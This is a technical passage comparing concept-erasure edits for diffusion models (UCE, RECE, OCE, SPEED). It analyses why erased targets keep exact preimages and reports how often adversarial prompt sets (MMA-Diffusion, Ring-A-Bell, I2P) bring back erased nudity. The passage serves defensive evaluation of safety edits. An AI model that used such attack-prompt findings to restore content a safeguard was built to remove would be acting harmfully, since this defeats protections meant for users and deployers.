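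Null spaces explain little of the gap in erasure between UCE and Double Projections on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE edited only the last word of each name, so it turned "golf ball" into something like "golf sphere", and the classifier still found golf balls in 56% of the images. Without golf balls and cassette players, the classifier found the erased object in an average of 1.3% of images for UCE and 0.8% for Double Projections. Double Projections still has the advantage in preservation over the other eight objects, with an average loss of 1.9 points compared with 5.0 for UCE.

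For FLUX, Zhang and colleagues edit layers that process the words before the encoder adds position information and mixes the words together. These layers therefore receive a preserved word as exactly the vector that the constraint protects, which may be why the losses are so small.

Forbidding changes to the anchor also affects whether the target can return. As noted earlier, the method's edit matrix $M$ is singular if the anchor is a combination of preserved concepts. To see why the target then has no exact preimage, suppose that some $x$ satisfies $M x = c$. The edit moves $x$ by $g = r^T x / \|r\|^2$ times the vector from target to anchor, where $r$ is the part of the target that the preserved concepts do not span, so $x = c - g\,(c^* - c)$. Since $r^T c^* = 0$, multiplying by $r^T$ and dividing by $\|r\|^2$ gives

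$$g = 1 + g ,$$

which is impossible. The same conflict arises in any edit of this form that keeps the anchor fixed and sends the target exactly to it. Protecting the anchor in RECE's rounds strictly enough would therefore remove the exact preimage as well as the damage to the anchor.

Near matches can still remain if $r$ is short. A short $r$ also harms concepts that are not on the preserved list, because an unlisted embedding $d$ moves by $r^T d / \|r\|^2$ times the vector from target to anchor, and this factor can grow as $r$ shrinks. A longer preserved list can therefore shift the damage to the concepts it leaves out.

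In the object tests, each target had one fixed anchor, such as "temple" for "church". The edits that Zhang and colleagues tested almost certainly left exact preimages, unless the preserved list included these anchors.

### Rotating the keys and values

OCE, the method in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, starts from a different idea of what must survive. Its edit has the form

$$W_{\text{new}} = Q\, W_{\text{old}}, \qquad Q^T Q = I ,$$

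where $Q$ rotates or reflects all the keys or values of a layer together. This keeps their lengths and the angles between them the same. The motivation comes from an experiment with pictures of a cat. Halving the weights had little effect, rotating each column of the matrix differently ruined the image, and applying one small rotation to the whole layer changed what the model drew. This is only a demonstration with one concept, but the method's results don't depend on it.

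In its simplest form, OCE finds the $Q$ that brings each target's output closest to its anchor's while changing the preserved outputs as little as possible. If the columns of $X$ are the outputs before the edit and the columns of $Y$ are the desired outputs, the singular value decomposition $Y X^T = U \Sigma V^T$ gives the exact solution, $Q = U V^T$. The final version replaces individual targets with the spaces that targets and anchors span, because exact requirements for many targets can conflict. For preservation, it adds an average over the token embeddings of 30,000 COCO captions. Removing this average raised the COCO FID after erasing 100 celebrities from 18.33 to 22.76.

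Unlike UCE, a rotation can't merge the target's output with the anchor's while keeping the anchor fixed, because it preserves the angle between them. This fits the paper's acknowledgment that results may be something between target and anchor. On the other hand, OCE computes a separate $Q$ for each matrix and applies it after that matrix has transformed the text embedding. The matrices share no common $M$ to invert, so an exact preimage normally doesn't exist.

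### Whether the repairs hold up under attack

Better preservation is of limited use if attack prompts can easily bring the concept back. Zhang and colleagues and the CEASE paper report no attack tests. The OCE paper tests its method and SPEED on nudity, each with and without extra RECE-style edits. The table shows how often each set of prompts produced nudity, then the scores on 1,000 COCO captions.

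| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 24% | 38% | 39% | 26.24 | 38.60 |
| RECE | 14% | 20% | 18% | 25.98 | 40.37 |
| SPEED | 20% | 24% | 20% | 26.29 | 37.82 |
| SPEED with extra edits | 10% | 1% | 0% | 26.03 | 39.51 |
| OCE | 11% | 12% | 5% | 26.33 | 38.31 |
| OCE with extra edits | 5% | 1% | 0% | 26.10 | 39.73 |

OCE's single edit did better than RECE on every measure, so a good first edit can work better than UCE followed by several more rounds. But adding RECE's extra edits made both newer methods more robust. The extra edits lowered the CLIP score by 0.23 to 0.26 and raised FID by 1.4 to 1.7, about the same as when they were added to UCE. OCE's gain in robustness suggests that the search still found useful vectors even though the model probably had no exact preimage.

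Some trained methods resist these prompts about as well but change ordinary pictures more. AdvUnlearn, for example, allowed nudity in 4% of the I2P images and none of the attack images, but its FID was 57.22.

Neither attack in the table adapts to the edited model, so the near-zero rates for SPEED and OCE are weak evidence of how well these methods would resist P4D or UnlearnDiff once someone can download the weights.
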